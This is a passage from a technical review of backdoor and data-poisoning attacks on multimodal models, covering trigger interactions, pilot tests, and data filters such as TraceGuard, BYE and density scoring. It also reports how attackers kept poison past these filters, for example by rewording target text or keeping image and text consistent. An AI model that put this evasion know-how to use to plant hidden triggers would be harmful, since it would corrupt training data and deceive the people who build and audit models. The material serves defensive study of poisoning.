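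These models process images through an object detector that stays fixed during training, and the detector often distorted or missed a plain patch used as the image trigger. With such patches, the question trigger alone activated the backdoor almost 30% of the time. Walmer and colleagues then designed patches that the detector registered strongly. With the best patch and a poison rate of 1%, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with both triggers, 1.1% with the question trigger alone and less than 0.3% with the image trigger alone. By the same calculation as before, the interaction is about 0.97.

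The speech model came close to this result without any single-trigger records, so a model can learn to require both triggers even when the attacker didn't intend it.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) repeats the comparison on two chat models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. It tests five planted behaviours:

- refusing to answer
- adding a fixed sentence to the answer
- complying with harmful requests
- calling a car a banana
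- answering as if every picture were the Mona Lisa

The researchers trained the models with both triggers at a poison rate of 1%, then tested each trigger separately. For the first three behaviours, the text trigger alone worked at least 98.3% of the time, while the image trigger alone worked at most 3.6% of the time. The image contributed more to the car-to-banana swap, which depends on the content of the picture. For instance, with one pair of triggers on LLaVA-1.5, the swap occurred 22.6% of the time with the text trigger alone, 9.7% with the image trigger alone and 36.4% with both.

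The swap also shows why a tester needs to measure v(none). With the same pair of triggers, Qwen2.5-VL made the swap 4.8% of the time with no trigger, 14.5% with the text trigger, 11.2% with the image trigger and 26.5% with both. The interaction is therefore 0.056, about a fifth of the success rate with both triggers. If the tester had assumed a baseline of zero, the interaction would have been 0.008 and the triggers would have seemed independent.

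*BackdoorVLM* then adds records with only one trigger and the correct answer, as Walmer and colleagues did. The effect depended heavily on the triggers. With one pair, used for the backdoor that adds a fixed sentence, the text trigger alone had worked on LLaVA-1.5 100% of the time. Adding these records cut that to 0.2%, and the image trigger alone never worked, while both together still worked 96.8% of the time. With a simpler pair and the refusal backdoor, the text trigger alone still worked 79.1% of the time, almost as often as both together (81.7%).

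### How far the result depends on the pilot

A pilot measures how exposed a stream is to the trigger the tester chose. In *BackdoorVLM*'s refusal test on LLaVA-1.5 at a poison rate of 1%, a small patch in the image never worked, while a faint picture blended over the whole image worked 97.3% of the time. At 5%, the patch worked 99.3% of the time. A tester who tried only the patch at 1% would have concluded that the image stream was safe.

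The same problem affects the zeros for the image stream in question answering, where Han and colleagues used a plain patch. Walmer and colleagues released a collection of 840 clean and backdoored question-answering models, some with only an image trigger. Those image backdoors succeeded 58.6% of the time on average with a plain patch and 89.0% with a patch designed for the detector. A question trigger alone worked every time, so questions are still the easier route, but image triggers can clearly work too. In the speech experiments, the size of the visual trigger also mattered. With a very small one, sound and video were about equally effective at planting the backdoor.

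A tester should therefore try at least two quite different triggers in each stream, and trust a ranking of the streams only if it holds for every trigger. The pilot model should also be similar in size to the final model. Walmer and colleagues found that larger question-answering models generally learned the two-trigger backdoor better, so a small pilot could understate the risk.

Research on robots shows that results from other models are a poor substitute for a pilot. *AttackVLA* compares triggers in three robot models at a poison rate of 4%. On average, the planted sequence of movements occurred in 66.7% of trials with a text trigger, 46.2% with an image trigger and 58.4% with both. Text alone did best on all three models, including OpenVLA. In the *DropVLA* experiments, however, image triggers were reliable on OpenVLA and text triggers were unreliable. Those experiments used much less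 poison and a simpler planted behaviour, and either difference could explain the reversal.

*FlowHijack* (2026) takes a shortcut by testing a robot model, π0, without planting a backdoor. When instructions had extra words or a missing noun, the model still identified the task from the camera image. The paper concluded that π0 relies mainly on vision and would probably ignore a text trigger. *AttackVLA*'s results for a related model, π0-fast, where the text trigger scored 55.0% and the image trigger 41.5%, suggest otherwise. The speech experiments also cast doubt on that conclusion, because the stream that mattered less in ordinary use was easier to poison.

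Even a thorough pilot measures only how susceptible a model is to backdoors. It can't reveal whether someone has already planted a different backdoor in the real model, because the tester doesn't know which trigger to put in the test inputs. Searching for an unknown trigger requires other methods. A share of zero also doesn't prove that a stream can't activate a backdoor. In *Under the Skin*, specially made images activated backdoors in some models trained without poisoned images.

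## Why checks on whole samples miss changes to one stream

A pilot can show which streams are exposed, but a builder has to check the records to find poison that is already in a dataset. The usual checks judge each record as a whole. Either a person approves it, or a program scores it and removes the records with the most suspicious scores. This works if poisoned records look unusual as a whole, but single-modality poisoning leaves most of each record authentic.

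### What reviewers can see

Human review relies on a person noticing the problem when they look at a poisoned record. It works best against re-pairing, but only if the reviewer sees both halves of the record together. Someone who checks photos and captions in separate batches would approve an aeroplane photo and a sheep caption that had been wrongly paired. People also tend to check the streams they can read. A false caption is easy to spot, but few reviewers would notice altered points in a LiDAR sweep.

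Xu and colleagues designed Shadowcast to pass human review and call its poisoned samples undetectable by human inspection. This is plausible, but the raters in their human study judged only whether the poisoned models' answers were coherent and relevant, so the study didn't test whether people can tell poisoned samples from clean ones. Hammoud and colleagues make a similar claim about their two sound triggers, a quiet tone and a band of high-frequency noise. They base it on spectrograms, pictures of a sound's frequencies over time, which show no clear traces of either trigger.

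Han and colleagues suggest that reviewers start with the samples that have the highest gradient scores. This would save time, but the score measures how much a sample contributes to a particular backdoor, so a defender would first have to guess the trigger and the target.

### Outliers in one stream

Outlier detection flags items whose embeddings are unusual compared with those of similar items. It has nothing to find in a stream that the attacker did not alter, which in re-pairing is every stream.

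Li and colleagues measured this for five attacks that keep each image-text pair plausible. They scored each sample by how densely other samples surround it and set the threshold to flag 5% of clean samples. In four of the attacks, the image check caught 3% to 7% of the poisoned samples, about as many as random removal would. The text check caught at most 5% in each of the five.

The exception was MP-Nav, where the image check found 75%. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the attack selects its samples, which concentrates the poisoned images in one part of the embedding space. Choosing samples for their effect can therefore make them easier to find. The poisoned texts in Shadowcast and MP-Nav also differed clearly from clean texts, but the check found none of them because it was set to flag differences in the opposite direction.

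### Outliers in the joint features

Joining all the features into one vector before looking for outliers makes a change to one stream harder to detect, because the authentic streams dilute the anomaly. Builders may still use this approach because they rarely know which stream an attacker might alter.

Suppose the vector has three equally weighted blocks, for camera, LiDAR and radar. Its squared distance from the average clean record is the sum of the three blocks' squared distances. To keep the numbers simple, rescale each block's squared distance into a score that averages 0 on clean records, with a standard deviation of 1. Assume that the three scores vary independently and follow a bell curve. The attacker's change raises the camera score by 3:

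camera block alone: 3 / 1 = 3 standard deviations

joint vector: 3 / √(1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1.7 standard deviations

The LiDAR and radar blocks contain no sign of the attack, but they add their own ordinary variation to the joint vector. With a limit that flags 5% of clean records, a check on the camera block finds 91% of the altered records, while a check on the joint vector finds 53%. Running a separate check on each block would normally cause more false alarms, but if the builder tightens the three limits so that together they flag 5% of clean records, the checks still find about 82% of the altered records. With K streams, joining the features weakens the signal by a factor of √K.

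If the attacker alters all three blocks by the same amount, the joint score rises by 9, or 5.2 standard deviations, and the check finds almost every altered record. Single-stream poisoning is harder to spot with checks that pool the streams.

### Clusters inside a trained model

Activation clustering takes a model trained on the suspect data and records its internal activations for each sample. It then sorts the samples into two groups by activation and compares each group with samples known to be clean. The method relies on the model processing poisoned samples differently enough for them to form a separate group.

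Hammoud and colleagues tried this check on video networks with five triggers. It found about 34% of the poisoned clips for each of three artificial triggers, but none when the trigger was motion blur or a short lag in the video. It also removed 13% to 15% of the clean clips, so removing clips at random would have worked better against blur and lag.

These networks didn't process sound, so the test doesn't show how an authentic second stream affects the result. The effect probably depends on the label. If an attacker alters the video of a drumming clip and labels it "accordion", the authentic drumming sound should make it stand out among the accordion clips. If the label is still "drumming", the sound makes the clip resemble the other drumming clips. Image-text datasets also often have no classes in which to look for a second group.

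### Ordinary disagreement between streams

An authentic stream is more useful when a check compares the altered stream with it. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each estimate the length of the vehicle ahead, and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9 in clean records. An attacker shifts the camera's estimate by 1.5 standard deviations. A camera estimate that far from the average is not unusual by itself, since about one clean record in seven is at least as far. But the LiDAR estimate predicts the camera's with a typical error of only √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations. The shift is about 3.4 times that error, and fewer than one clean record in a thousand would show a gap that large.

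If the correlation is only 0.5, the typical error rises to 0.87. The same shift is then 1.7 times the error, and about one clean record in twelve has a gap that large. Anything that makes authentic streams disagree therefore makes an attacker's changes harder to detect.

Web captions often match their pictures only loosely. Li and colleagues tested Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC), a filter that uses a vision-language model to check whether a text fits its picture. VDC removed about 31% of the clean pairs in a sample of CC3M, whose captions come from web pages, but only about 10% of those from COCO, whose captions people wrote for the pictures. On CIRR, a dataset in which the text describes how to change one picture into another, it removed 66%. Some of these removals are mistakes, but the differences between datasets suggest that much of the disagreement between text and picture is real.

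Sensors also fall out of alignment or sync with each other. If a camera turns by half a degree relative to the LiDAR, an object 50 metres away appears about 44 centimetres out of place. If a recorder running at ten frames a second drops a camera frame and pairs the LiDAR sweep with the next frame, a car approaching at 30 metres a second appears 3 metres out of place. A check that tolerates such errors also has to tolerate malicious changes of the same size. None of the studies cited here measures how common these faults are in driving data, so it is hard to say how much they help an attacker hide changes.

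An attacker can also use an ordinary fault as the trigger. Hammoud and colleagues planted backdoors in video networks, using motion blur, compression glitches and lags of two or three frames as triggers. The attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time on three datasets, and accuracy on clean clips fell by less than two percentage points. A reviewer who noticed the blur would have little reason to suspect an attack. The STRIP defence also failed to separate the poisoned clips from clean ones. It blends a suspect clip with clean ones and looks for predictions that stay unusually certain.

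### Similarity scores, attack by attack

CLIPScore and VDC both assume that poisoned pairs match less well than authentic ones. In September 2026, Li and colleagues ran both filters on 19 attacks, and their results can be used to check when this assumption holds.

The table below covers nine of them. Carlini and Terzis introduced the patch backdoor and targeted poisoning, and MM-Poison is the re-pairing attack by Yang and colleagues. ToxicTextCLIP poisons only text. *C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) relabels unaltered photos that show a chosen concept. Concept-Guided Backdoor also uses a concept in unaltered photos as its trigger and adds a target phrase to the text. Text-Guided Backdoor combines a trigger word with slight changes to the image.

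The percentages are the shares of poisoned samples that each filter removed, with the share of clean samples in brackets.

| Attack | What the attacker altered | Do picture and text visibly disagree? | CLIPScore | VDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Only the pairing | Yes | 100% (4.8%) | 32.0% (31.0%) |
| MM-Poison | Only the pairing | Yes | 99.7% (4.7%) | 99.2% (10.1%) |
| Patch backdoor | Image, with a false caption | Yes | 97.4% (4.6%) | 98.4% (31.0%) |
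| ToxicTextCLIP | Text | Not reported | 93.7% (4.1%) | 93.8% (31.1%) |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Image and text | No | 9.1% (4.8%) | 74.7% (65.5%) |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | Text | No | 7.9% (4.9%) | 14.8% (10.0%) |
| C² Attack | Label, which serves as the text | Depends on the concept | 1.1% (5.1%) | 18.3% (25.2%) |
| Shadowcast | Image, with new matching text | No | 0% (5.2%) | 14.0% (23.4%) |
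| MP-Nav | Probably the same as Shadowcast | No | 0% (5.1%) | 0% (23.4%) |

Li and colleagues probably used the Shadowcast version of MP-Nav rather than the re-pairing version, because they describe MP-Nav's pairs as plausible and run it on the same training set as Shadowcast.

The CLIPScore filter's average recall over all 19 attacks is 36.5%, but it removed more than 93% of the poison in six attacks and at most 26% in the other thirteen.

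An attacker who alters one stream creates a mismatch that can expose the attack, and detection becomes hard when the attacker keeps the streams consistent on the surface. The patch backdoor and Shadowcast both alter the image, yet CLIPScore removed 97% of the poison in the first and 0% in the second. They differ in whether the picture still fits the text. A patched photo of a dog doesn't match its caption about basketball, whereas Shadowcast pairs a picture of Biden with a text about Biden. Results also varied between attacks that alter the text, with CLIPScore removing 94% of the poison in ToxicTextCLIP and 8% in Concept-Guided Backdoor, so the choice of stream doesn't explain the difference.

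Shadowcast doesn't remove the mismatch completely. In a separate measurement, Li and colleagues found that the typical poisoned pair had a worse CLIPScore than the typical clean pair, by about half the interquartile range of the clean scores (the spread of their middle half). But clean pairs also vary in how well they match, so only 2% of the poisoned pairs scored worse than the limit that flags the worst 5% of clean pairs.

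VDC removed so many clean samples that it does worse than it first appears. It removed Shadowcast, MP-Nav and C² samples less often than clean ones. Shadowcast probably escapes because each text starts as a vision-language model's description of the picture, so it may match the picture better than many authentic texts do. It is harder to explain why VDC removed only 32% of the targeted poisoning samples, since their pictures and texts visibly disagree and CLIPScore removed them all.

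The C² result may have a simpler cause than stealth. Hu and colleagues' default set-up uses "airplane" as both the trigger concept and the target label. Most of the relabelled pictures could then be real aeroplanes with correct labels, so CLIPScore would have no mismatch to detect. A high attack success rate would also be weak evidence that the attack worked, because a clean model would give aeroplanes the same label. Li and colleagues don't name the concept they used, so this is only a guess. The images are also only 32 × 32 pixels, which could make any similarity score less reliable.

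The evaluation reports two very different results for BadCLIP, an attack with an optimised image trigger. CLIPScore removed 98% of BadCLIP's poisoned samples in the main comparison but found only 2% in the separate measurement, at a similar false positive rate. The two experiments may have used different versions of the attack, and a reader shouldn't rely on either figure alone.

Removing 94% of the ToxicTextCLIP samples with CLIPScore lowered the attack's success rate by only 46 percentage points.

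More generally, Li and colleagues explain that checks on individual samples can fail because an attack depends on the combined effect of its samples. Suppose 50 poisoned samples each contribute a gradient of length 1, all pointing the same way. Their sum has a length of 50, while the sum for 50 clean samples with unrelated gradients of the same length is only about √50 ≈ 7. Each sample's gradient has a length of 1 in both groups, so a poisoned sample need not look unusual by itself.

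### Comparison with whole-sample poisoning

If an attacker alters every stream, no authentic stream is left for comparison. In the vehicle example, suppose the attacker shifts both the camera and LiDAR estimates by 1.5 standard deviations. The camera shift expected from the LiDAR estimate is then 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The actual shift differs from this by 0.15, about a third of the typical error, so comparing the two sensors would reveal almost nothing. A defender would have to rely on the origin of the files, patterns shared by many records or another recording of the same scene.

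The figures for Text-Guided Backdoor, which alters both streams, fit this reasoning. CLIPScore removed only 9% of its poisoned samples. VDC removed 75% of them, but it also removed 66% of the clean data, so it barely distinguished poisoned samples from clean ones.

Shadowcast, the usual example of a hard-to-detect image attack, is also close to whole-sample poisoning, because its attacker changes the picture and supplies the text. Xu and colleagues explain that an ordinary caption may not express the intended concept clearly enough, which can make the poison much weaker. For example, a description of a meal may not mention health. Someone who can alter only the images would have to find pictures whose existing captions contain the right message. This seems feasible when the concept is a well-known person, but harder when it is a persuasive claim about food.

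Whole-sample poisoning helps to hide an attack only if the changes to the different streams fit together, which usually takes more access and work. If an attacker adds an obvious pattern to every stream without making the streams agree, the defender has more evidence, and a check on the joint features becomes more effective.

None of the studies cited here compares how easy the two kinds of poisoning are to detect under controlled conditions. Han and colleagues compare one altered stream with several, but they measure only attack success. They argue that attacks with mixed triggers are harder to defend against because a model can learn up to 2^K − 1 different backdoor features, but they don't test this with a detector. Hammoud and colleagues also vary the number of poisoned streams, but they run activation clustering only on video. The 19 attacks that Li and colleagues evaluate differ in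 dataset, poison rate, trigger and target, so any of these could contribute to the differences in the table.

A controlled comparison would use one dataset, one target and the same number of poisoned records, and vary only which streams the attacker alters. It would also have to match the attacks' success rates, since we learn little when a weak attack escapes detection. Each condition would need one version in which the streams visibly disagree and another in which they agree. Li and colleagues come closest, with three attacks that adapt the images, the text or both, but they designed these attacks to evade their own filter and don't report results for the other filters.

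## Screening training data by comparing the streams

A poisoned record can look ordinary by itself but stand out when a filter compares it with other records. Similar photos usually have similar captions, and similar LiDAR sweeps usually have similar camera frames. An attacker who changes one stream tends to break that link, often in the same way across many records.

TraceGuard, a filter by Li and colleagues, checks image-text data for such breaks. It runs before training, uses only public encoders and needs no assumptions about the attack or the poison rate.

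### Why poisoned records have something in common

An attacker can disguise every record, but together the records still have to change the model. Let J measure how strongly the trained model shows the planted behaviour. Li and colleagues approximate the rise in J that the poison causes as

rise in J ≈ ε × sum over shared patterns of (share of poisoned records with the pattern × their average effect on J)

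Here ε is the poison rate, and a shared pattern could be a trigger phrase or a false link between two people. If the poison rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the sum must be ten times as large to produce the same result. At least one pattern must then be common among the poisoned records, have a strong effect in the records that carry it, or both.

Records reinforce each other when training on them changes the parameters in the same direction. In a linear layer, the inner product of two records' gradients equals the inner product of their inputs to the layer multiplied by the inner product of their output gradients. Poisoned records with the same target have similar output gradients, so they reinforce each other strongly if their inputs are also similar. Before training, the defender has no gradients but can look for records that are close together in one stream and unusually far apart in the other.

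That last step is only a prediction, because the argument concerns the model under attack, while TraceGuard measures embeddings from a separate encoder, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. To test the prediction, Li and colleagues weakened five attacks without changing the poison rate. As the attacks got weaker, their poisoned records generally moved closer to clean ones on TraceGuard's signals.

### Signals from neighbouring records

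For every record, TraceGuard finds the ten most similar images and the ten most similar texts in the dataset. Neighbour support measures whether records that are close in one stream are also close in the other:

image-to-text support = average similarity between the record's text and the texts of its k nearest images

Text-to-image support swaps the two streams. In both directions, low support is suspicious.

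This example compares two records. In the first, a Shadowcast record, a picture of Biden has an embedding like that of a Trump photo, and the text describes Biden. The second has an unaltered photo of Biden and a similar text. The numbers are invented, and k is 3.

| | Clean pair | Poisoned pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest images | Three photos of Biden | Three photos of Trump |
| Similarity of the image to those images | 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.89, 0.87 |
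| Similarity of the text to their texts | 0.84, 0.80, 0.76 | 0.54, 0.50, 0.46 |

clean pair: (0.84 + 0.80 + 0.76) / 3 = 0.80

poisoned pair: (0.54 + 0.50 + 0.46) / 3 = 0.50

In practice, Shadowcast adds dozens of altered pictures with similar texts, so some of a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are probably poisoned too. If the third neighbour were another poisoned record with a text similarity of 0.90, the support would rise to about 0.65. Poisoned records can thus raise each other's support, which may be why screening by image-to-text support alone caught only 17% of Shadowcast's poison.

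Low support can also have an innocent cause. A photo of a rare subject may have no close match in the dataset, so its "nearest" images have unrelated texts. The support gap allows for this:

support gap = average similarity of the image to its nearest images − image-to-text support

In the example, the gap is 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08 for the clean pair and 0.89 − 0.50 = 0.39 for the poisoned one. For a rare subject, both terms are low, so the gap stays small. TraceGuard calculates the gap in both directions and keeps the larger value.

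Neighbour disagreement compares two routes through the dataset. One goes from a record to its image neighbours and then to their text neighbours, and the other takes the steps in reverse order. From the clean pair, both routes lead to other records about Biden. From the poisoned pair, the image-first route leads to records about Trump and the text-first route to records about Biden. In symbols,

disagreement of record i = length of row i of (P_x P_y − P_y P_x)

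where P_x holds the probabilities of stepping from each record to its image neighbours, and P_y does the same for text. With three neighbours and equal weights, each route can end at nine records with a probability of 1/9 each. If both routes end at the same nine, the disagreement is 0. If they end at 18 different records, it is √(18 × (1/9)²) ≈ 0.47.

### Signals from repeated words

The remaining two signals need text. Phrase frequency is the share of the dataset's texts that contain a phrase, and TraceGuard keeps the highest value among the phrases in each record. A repeated target phrase raises this value, but stock phrases in ordinary captions do too, so frequency alone is weak evidence.

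The phrase-removal signal measures how much image-to-text support changes when each phrase is deleted in turn. Suppose an attacker has added a phrase to a caption about a dog, and the caption's support is 0.55 with the phrase and 0.75 without it. The gain from deleting the phrase is 0.20. A large gain suggests that the phrase doesn't belong with the picture.

Li and colleagues measured how much poison each signal finds alone, with a threshold that flags 5% of clean records:

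| Signal | BadCLIP | Shadowcast | MP-Nav | Text-Guided Backdoor | Concept-Guided Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | 0% | 17% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Text-to-image support | 4% | 6% | 80% | 6% | 8% |
| Support gap | 8% | 70% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 16% | 90% | 75% | 9% | 29% |
| Phrase frequency | 28% | 2% | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| Phrase removal | 4% | 72% | 55% | 5% | 8% |

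The best signal depends on the attack, and none detects more than 28% of BadCLIP's poison. Any filter that used only one signal would miss most of the poison in several of these attacks.

### From six signals to a removal decision

TraceGuard combines the signals in seven steps:

1. Rank all records on each signal, with the most suspicious at the top.
2. Build five combined rankings. One uses support in both directions, and one uses disagreement. Two pair phrase removal with phrase frequency or with the support gap, taking each record's worse position. The fifth takes its worst position on any signal.
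3. Count how many of the five rankings place each record in their top 10%. This agreement count runs from 0 to 5.
4. Choose the ranking whose top records most often have high counts.
5. Choose a cutoff on that ranking.
6. Look for a more sharply defined group of records than the one above the cutoff.
7. Remove that group, or everything above the cutoff if no better group exists.

A simple average of the six rankings would hide an attack that shows up on only one or two signals. Li and colleagues tested averaging against five attacks, removing as many records as TraceGuard does. The attacks still succeeded 24% to 100% of the time, compared with at most 3.2% with TraceGuard.

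TraceGuard finds the cutoff by testing a fixed list of shares from 1% to 70% of the dataset. For each share p, the contrast c is the mean agreement count above the cutoff minus the mean below it. TraceGuard then picks the share with the largest p × (c − 2) among those with a contrast of at least 1.

Each ranking places 10% of the records in its top 10%, so the mean count over the whole dataset is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With invented counts, the calculation could look like this:

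| Share above the cutoff | Mean count above | Mean count below | Contrast | p × (c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 0.46 | 4.04 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 0.27 | 2.33 | 0.033 |

TraceGuard would choose 5% here. A 1% cutoff gives a higher contrast but misses many suspicious records, while a 10% cutoff adds many ordinary ones. The formula also limits how much data this step can remove. Even if every high ranking fell within the top 30%, the contrast would be at most 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.7 and the score would be negative, so larger removals have to come mainly from step 6.

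In step 6, TraceGuard looks for phrases that are common above the cutoff but rare in the whole dataset, and collects every record that contains one. If it finds none, it looks for a small group at the top of a ranking followed by a sharp drop in the signal's value. This step can matter more than the cutoff. On MP-Nav, this step and the final selection raised recall from 5% to 100% and cut the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

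### Results on 19 attacks

Over all 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean records. It removed at least 90% of the poison in every attack. The share of clean records it removed ranged from 0% on three attacks to 16.2% on BadMLLM, a backdoor in a chat model. VDC removed the next-highest average share of the poison, 46.9%, along with 23.0% of the clean records.

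After training on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 cases and at most 10% in 17. The filter did not cause the low rates in two of the 17, because CorruptEncoder and CBV succeeded only 0.02% and 4.4% of the time without it, and both rates rose slightly after filtering.

Deleting data can weaken an attack by itself, so Li and colleagues also removed the same number of records at random. After random removal, BadCLIP++, a stealthier successor to BadCLIP, still succeeded 88.8% of the time. Its success rate was 4.2% after TraceGuard and 5.6% after removing every poisoned record and no clean ones.

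Filtering lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 18.8 percentage points for Shadowcast and 14.2 for MP-Nav. False positives don't explain these losses, because performance was still about 20 points below the unfiltered model in both cases when the researchers removed only the poisoned records that TraceGuard had found. The model apparently also learned something useful for ordinary tasks from the poisoned records.

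The timed steps, which exclude training, took 30 to 60 minutes for about 100,000 records and three to four hours for about 590,000. Li and colleagues did not run the filter on anything close to the billions of pairs in the largest web datasets.

### Where TraceGuard fails

On ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons only text, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. A separate set of training runs shows why:

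| Records removed | ToxicTextCLIP success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 91.7% |
| Only the poison that TraceGuard found | 79.0% |
| All the poison | 1.6% |

The 8.7% of the poison that remained was enough to keep the attack working. The filter may even have helped the attacker by removing clean records that counteracted the poison, although each figure comes from a single training run.

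The poison rate also affects detection, but a higher rate doesn't always make poison easier to find. When Li and colleagues resampled the BadCLIP++ data at different rates, TraceGuard missed every poisoned record at all four tested rates between 0% and 5%, while removing 10% of the dataset. At 20% it found them all. A low rate can't be the only reason for the misses, because TraceGuard found all the poison in the main BadCLIP++ test, where its removal figures imply a rate of only about 0.3%. On Concept-Guided Backdoor, recall fell from 100% to 3.4% when the poison rate rose from 10% to 20%.

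The procedure always removes some data, even from a clean dataset. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of three clean datasets and 20% of a clean mixture from four sources. The mixture lost 41% of its CC3M pairs but only 6% of its COCO validation pairs, although CC3M lost only 5% when screened alone. A builder who combines several sources could lose much of one source's data without any attack, and should check removal rates for each source separately.

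An attacker who knows the method can try to evade it. Li and colleagues varied the wording of the target text, changed the images to agree better with their neighbours, or did both:

| Attack and change | Success without filter | Recall | Success after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, eight wordings | 87.2% | 100% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++, changed images and four wordings | 8.1% | 1% | 10.2% |
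| MP-Nav, original | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, changed images | 3.9% | 75% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |

For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, the changes that lowered recall also ruined the attack, as the theory predicts. Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample, because two wordings were enough to hide most of the poison without clearly weakening the attack. Its results varied widely between training runs, so the exact success rates are unreliable, but the drop in recall is large.

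Results also depend on the encoder. With the default encoder, TraceGuard found all of Shadowcast's poison. With two other versions of CLIP, it found only 2% and 3%. With OpenCLIP, it found all the poison but also removed half the clean records. A screen that finds one attack can still miss another in the same dataset. In a dataset with equal numbers of records from four attacks, TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poison from three of them but less than 1% of BadCLIP++'s.

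### What the averages mean when poison is rare

Suppose a dataset has a million pairs, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and TraceGuard performs at its average rates:

| | In the dataset | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 1,000 | 984 | 16 |
| Clean pairs | 999,000 | about 53,700 | about 945,300 |

Fewer than 2% of the removed pairs are poisoned, so removal is poor evidence against whoever supplied a pair. A reviewer who checked 50 removed pairs at random would expect to find about one that was poisoned. Reviewing the phrases that TraceGuard used to collect its final group would be more efficient, since one phrase can account for hundreds of records.

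The remaining 16 pairs could still matter, since Carlini and Terzis's attack needed only three false pairs. The averages may also not hold at a poison rate of 0.1%, given the BadCLIP++ failures at low rates. A builder could test this by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the dataset at the expected rate, running the filter and training on the remaining data.

### Other filters for image-text data

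*LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2024) compares each image-text pair with its neighbours to find wrong captions. Its score adds three distances: between the image and its own text, between that text and the texts paired with the nearest images, and between the image and the images paired with the nearest texts. Neighbours that look mislabelled themselves count for less.

LEMoN was tested on captioned images with about 40% of the captions deliberately mixed up, not on poisoned data. On COCO, when tuned on labelled examples, it scored a wrong pair worse than a correct one 95.6% of the time, compared with 93.8% for plain CLIP similarity. With fixed settings the figure was 92.0%, so the neighbours gave no advantage there. LEMoN should be good at finding re-paired records, but its neighbour terms resemble TraceGuard's support signals, which found little of Shadowcast's poison on their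 own.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, take a different approach. They train CLIP on the suspect data and look for images in sparse neighbourhoods. The trigger pulls poisoned images into a tight group far from everything else. In a random batch of 1,024 images with a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image has about a 90% chance of being the only one (0.9999^1023 ≈ 0.90), so its nearest neighbours are distant clean images. Their simplest density score is

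score = average over the k nearest neighbours of (distance from the image to its kth neighbour / distance from that neighbour to its own kth neighbour)

A score well above 1 means the image is more isolated than its neighbours. With a ResNet-50 encoder, this score ranked a poisoned image above a clean one at least 97% of the time for each of the ten attacks tested. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, the figure fell to 71% for a clean-label attack. Removing the most isolated 10% of images and retraining cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1%.

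The method also found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted, so a filter can be useful even when there is no attacker. CC3M contains 798 similar images that share a caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from a public OpenCLIP model trained on the related CC12M dataset, and the trigger worked on 98.9% of test images.

Li and colleagues tested the same method on 19 attacks and got very different results, with an average recall of 7.4%. For the patch backdoor, the original study's ranking figure of 99.86% implies a recall of at least 97% at a 5% false positive rate, but Li and colleagues measured 4.8%. They used 100,000 pairs from CC3M, while Huang and colleagues used 2.3 million, which might explain part of the difference. Until someone explains the rest, a builder should test the method on planted poison before relying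 on it.

For chat models, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, propose BYE. It fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, then measures how the model distributes its attention over the image when it begins an answer. If a_t is the share of attention on patch t, the entropy is

H = −(sum over all patches of a_t × log a_t)

LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches. Attention spread evenly over all of them has an entropy of log 576 ≈ 6.4, compared with log 10 ≈ 2.3 if it is spread evenly over only ten. A small trigger concentrates attention on a few patches, so BYE removes the group of samples with unusually low entropy.

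With 10% of the samples poisoned, BYE found 80% to 99.8% of the poison, and 92% to 99.9% of what it removed was poisoned. These figures are much better than those in the base-rate example, partly because poison was 100 times as common. BYE also needs the low-entropy samples to form a visible group, and a handful of records might not form one. *TCAP* (2026) adds that entropy falls sharply only when the trigger covers a few patches. Shadowcast has no trigger, so there is no obvious reason why BYE would detect it.

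### Comparing what each sensor detects

None of the studies cited here tests a cross-sensor filter on poisoned driving data, so an operator has to adapt checks from research on ordinary faults, annotation errors and live attacks.

The most direct check uses two detectors, one that takes only camera images and another that takes only LiDAR data. The operator runs both on every training record, matches the objects they find and compares position, size and class. Both detectors must be trained on trusted data, because a detector trained on the suspect records may have learned the planted behaviour.

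The comparison also has to include the label. BadFusion and the attack by Chaturvedi and colleagues on LiDAR both leave a normal car in both streams and falsify the box. If the triggers don't disturb the trusted detectors, four kinds of record should give these results:

| Record | Camera detector | LiDAR detector | Label | Visible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in one stream, shrunken box | Normal car | Normal car | Very small car | Label against both sensors |
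| Trigger in one stream, deleted box | Normal car | Normal car | No car | Label against both sensors |
| Frame joined to a sweep from another moment | Car in one place | Car in another | Matches one of them | Camera against LiDAR |
| Trigger in the LiDAR, correct label | Normal car | Normal car | Normal car | None |

A check that compared only the two sensors would therefore miss the best-documented attacks on driving data. Builders can already check labels automatically. Freund, Naumann and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations*, offer an open-source tool that finds nine common errors in multi-sensor railway data, though they designed it to catch mistakes, not attacks.

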